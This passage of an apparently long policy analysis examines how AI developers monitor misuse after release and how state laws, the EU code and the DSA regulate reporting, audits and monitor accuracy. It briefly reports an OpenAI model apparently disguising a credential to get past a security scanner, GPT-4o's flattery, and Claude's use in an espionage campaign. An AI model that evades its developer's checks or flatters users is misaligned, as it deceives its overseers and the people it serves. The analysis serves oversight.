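| Outside checks | Independent evaluators get access to models | Framework describes any use of third parties | Similar to California | Yearly independent audit |
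| Required monitoring method, detection rate or trigger value | None | None | None | None |

California and Illinois also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Lawmakers could have required companies to measure and report their detection rate (recall) without setting a minimum. A 90% minimum would mean little unless the law also specified the attacks in the test, and attackers would change their methods long before legislators updated the list.

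The state laws also leave out companies that only host someone else's open-weight model. The duties fall on whoever trained the model, even though only the host can see the traffic.

### Which incidents a company must report

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers few of the cases providers have published. Most kinds of incident it lists require death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts only if a single incident involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code would almost certainly not qualify.

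The EU code has much lower thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, gives these deadlines for a first report once a company knows that its model was involved:

| Harm that the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
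| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

If Anthropic had recognised Claude's role on the first day of its ten-day espionage investigation, the five-day deadline would have fallen halfway through. The code allows an incomplete first report in such cases, but requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The company also has to include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as counts of near misses, which is one way aggregate data reaches a regulator.

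Deciding whether a model "indirectly led to" a death is difficult. If a person described violent thoughts to a chatbot and later killed someone, the death might or might not count. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, which gives companies some leeway.

California does require a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt. The duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's long-running model probably deceived the company in this way when it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. Whether that showed a material increase in catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI makes that judgement first.

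All these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, which gives companies an incentive to detect fewer incidents. Suppose two companies each have ten reportable incidents in a year. One has good monitors, and finds and reports eight. The other finds and reports two, so it looks four times as safe. From 2027 California must publish anonymous yearly totals, but the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, so readers won't be able to tell a careful company from a lucky or inattentive one.

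### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may have to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies.

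The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework and the publication rules, and assesses its internal controls. This test could be demanding if the framework contains precise commitments. For example, if the developer commits to having staff review every high-risk biology flag within an hour, an auditor can sample flags and check the review times. But almost any monitor will pass if the developer commits only to "monitor for misuse".

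The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Under the Senate's text, the state agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy, although another clause implies that they may sometimes have the full one. It would be better to always give them the full report, since they are supposed to decide whether the redactions are justified.

Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company that just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. Reputational damage from a published failure will probably matter more than the fine.

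OpenAI has endorsed the approach shared by the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

### ChatGPT and the 45-million-user threshold

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead bases its strictest duties on how many people use a service. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated "very large". A chatbot with modest abilities could therefore reach this threshold when a dangerous model with a thousand customers would not.

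The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, three and a half times the threshold for designation. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* notes that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission considered ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web to answer prompts.

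OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. It must assess and reduce risks including illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being and elections. Independent auditors will check this work every year, and vetted researchers can apply for data. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, far more than under the state laws.

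The DSA also comes closest to requiring error rates, since services that moderate content automatically must report indicators of their tools' accuracy and possible rate of error, though it sets no maximum. It is less clear whether this covers a monitor that scans private prompts for signs of a cyberattack, because legislators had public posts and search results in mind. The designation names ChatGPT, so it doesn't clearly cover OpenAI's API, which many businesses use to run their agents. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to stay open until the Commission's supervision begins.

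### What the companies promise

Because the state laws make a developer follow its own framework, what the framework says matters a great deal.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" level of ability in a dangerous field. To show that its safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI can argue that monitoring and enforcement will catch malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. It can also rely on the model's refusals or on limiting access to trusted customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

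The framework sets no minimum recall, no maximum time to detection, and no failure rate at which OpenAI must withdraw a released model. California's attorney general could sue OpenAI for breaking its framework, but would have trouble proving that a particular amount of undetected misuse was "unacceptable".

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made a firmer promise. Before releasing a model that needed its stronger "ASL-3" protections, Anthropic had to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly, and choose in advance the evidence that would show the safeguards were working. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, is built around published Risk Reports and plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. It dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid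 slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Both companies' exceptions make some sense, because one company's restraint does little good if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, but they also let the least careful developer influence everyone's standards.

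xAI's framework of August 2025 is unusual in giving a number. It required models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries in tests of misuse. That is easy for an outsider to check, but not very strict. At that rate, 14 independent attempts would give a person about a 51% chance of at least one answer, so the number makes sense only if something else, such as closing accounts, limits the attempts. The framework did say that xAI might revoke accounts or temporarily shut a system down in response to an imminent threat.

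A company can also legally weaken its framework, for example by dropping a promise to monitor. But California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't make the change quietly.

### The case for correcting models after release

The main argument for relying on monitoring is that nobody can foresee every misuse. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued that tests before release will miss some dangerous abilities and uses, so developers need a prepared way to respond afterwards. They described corrections such as restricting particular users, capping how often people use a model, blocking a feature or a type of use, and shutting the model down. They borrowed a four-part process from cybersecurity, in which the developer prepares, monitors, acts, and then recovers and learns from the incident.

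The GPT-4o rollback supports their argument. OpenAI's tests missed the model's flattery, but the company rolled the model back within days because it still controlled it and had an earlier version ready. It couldn't have done this if the weights had been published. The EU code similarly suggests that companies widen access to a new model gradually as monitoring results come in.

Corrections work poorly when the harm is fast or irreversible. Closing accounts didn't recover the data that spies had already stolen using Claude. A company also has a financial reason to delay a shutdown. The promise of later correction therefore doesn't excuse weak testing before release, particularly for biological weapons, where the first failure could cause irreversible harm.

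### Objections to private monitoring

Monitoring lets companies scan conversations in which people discuss their health, marriages and politics. Limits on who can read the text, which the retention dispute was largely about, reduce the risk of misuse but don't remove it. A company that trains classifiers from written rules can start looking for something new by writing a new rule. A government could order the company to look for the government's critics, and users would notice nothing. Companies should therefore publish every category of conversation they search for and let an auditor confirm that they search for no others.

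Commercial conflicts of interest are harder to fix. A provider decides whether to close accounts that pay it, and one large customer may spend as much in a month as thousands of small ones. The provider also has more reason to look for distillation, which hurts it directly, than for fraud, whose victims are usually strangers. Anthropic's detailed accounts of distillation may partly reflect this. The company would be more convincing if it published equally detailed figures on harms that don't directly affect it.

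Verified access also favours people backed by an employer. Providers could let universities, professional bodies and established open-source projects vouch for people. This would spread access more widely and leave less of the decision to the provider, but it would also give criminals more organisations to deceive.

These objections are better reasons to put monitoring under outside supervision than to abandon it, because a provider that never looked across accounts would have missed most of the campaigns described so far.

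### Sharing usage data with governments

In a 2024 paper on the role of governments in monitoring AI after release, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop proposed that governments collect data on how people use AI. They wanted to link this data to information about how companies build models into products and what incidents and effects follow. Other industries already share data of this kind. Linking the data would help because each party has only some of it. A provider might see a rise in requests for fake invoices and a bank might see a rise in invoice fraud, but neither can easily show that the first caused the second.

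Companies can object that usage data reveals trade secrets, and privacy advocates can object that governments are less trustworthy holders of it than companies. Both objections are much weaker for totals than for transcripts. Each quarter, a provider could report how many conversations fell into each category of harm, how many accounts it closed and how many appeals succeeded.

However, suppressing small counts can hide rare harms, as Clio's minimum cluster sizes can. If the rules suppressed any count below 100, a regulator would learn about 40,000 cases of spam but not about 12 serious attempts to make a weapon. Rare, grave harms need a separate confidential channel that gives case details to a few named recipients. The EU's incident reports could do this for harm that has occurred, but the regulator would learn of a failed attempt only if it were reported as a near miss connected with a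 serious incident.

Governments also need people who can interpret the data. In 2025, the chairs of the EU code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and pay enough to compete for technical experts.

### What outsiders can check today

Some facts about a provider's safeguards are easy to verify, while others remain entirely in its hands:

| Question | Who can check |
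|---|---|
| Has the company published a framework and a report on its model? | Anyone |
| What are the usage caps and general enforcement rules? | Any customer, though providers may enforce them differently |
| How easily does the model give harmful help? | Evaluators with permission and access |
| Does the provider detect a planted attack? | Testers, if the provider cooperates |
| What triggers action, and how many accounts reach the trigger? | The provider |
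| What share of flags are correct? | The provider, if its staff can read the flagged cases |
| What share of real misuse does the monitor catch? | Nobody directly; the provider can estimate it |
| Has an employee read or kept data against the rules? | The provider, and some customers through access logs |

The EU code improves the situation in the third row. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They can't punish evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But evaluators get access to models, not to customer traffic, so they can find a weakness without learning whether anyone has used it. The EU's AI Office sees more because it receives a full report on each model and, for the most capable ones, usually an update every six months,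 while the public gets at most a summary.

Outsiders also have some protection against false claims. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects employees who disclose serious dangers related to that risk. These rules might deter a company from inventing a figure, but not from choosing to report the figures that make it look good.

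An auditor could do much better with a few days inside a provider. Suppose the auditor draws 200 flagged conversations at random and finds 40 harmful. The monitor's precision is then about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 26%. The auditor could publish this figure without revealing a trigger value or anyone's conversation. Measuring recall would take longer because it requires planted attacks. The UK's principles for safeguard evaluation already encourage outsiders to help with these.

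Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something close to this. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accept them whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. As far as public reporting showed in early October 2026, no embedded evaluators had started work at either company.

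The value of outside evaluators will depend mostly on what they can inspect and publish. Evaluators who see only unreleased models will add little to what is known about monitoring. They would need access to flag counts, trigger values and a sample of closed cases, along with the right to publish after a fixed delay, which evaluators have under the EU code. The provider's promises to its customers complicate this access. For example, Anthropic's own staff can't read the conversations that its largest customers now store themselves.
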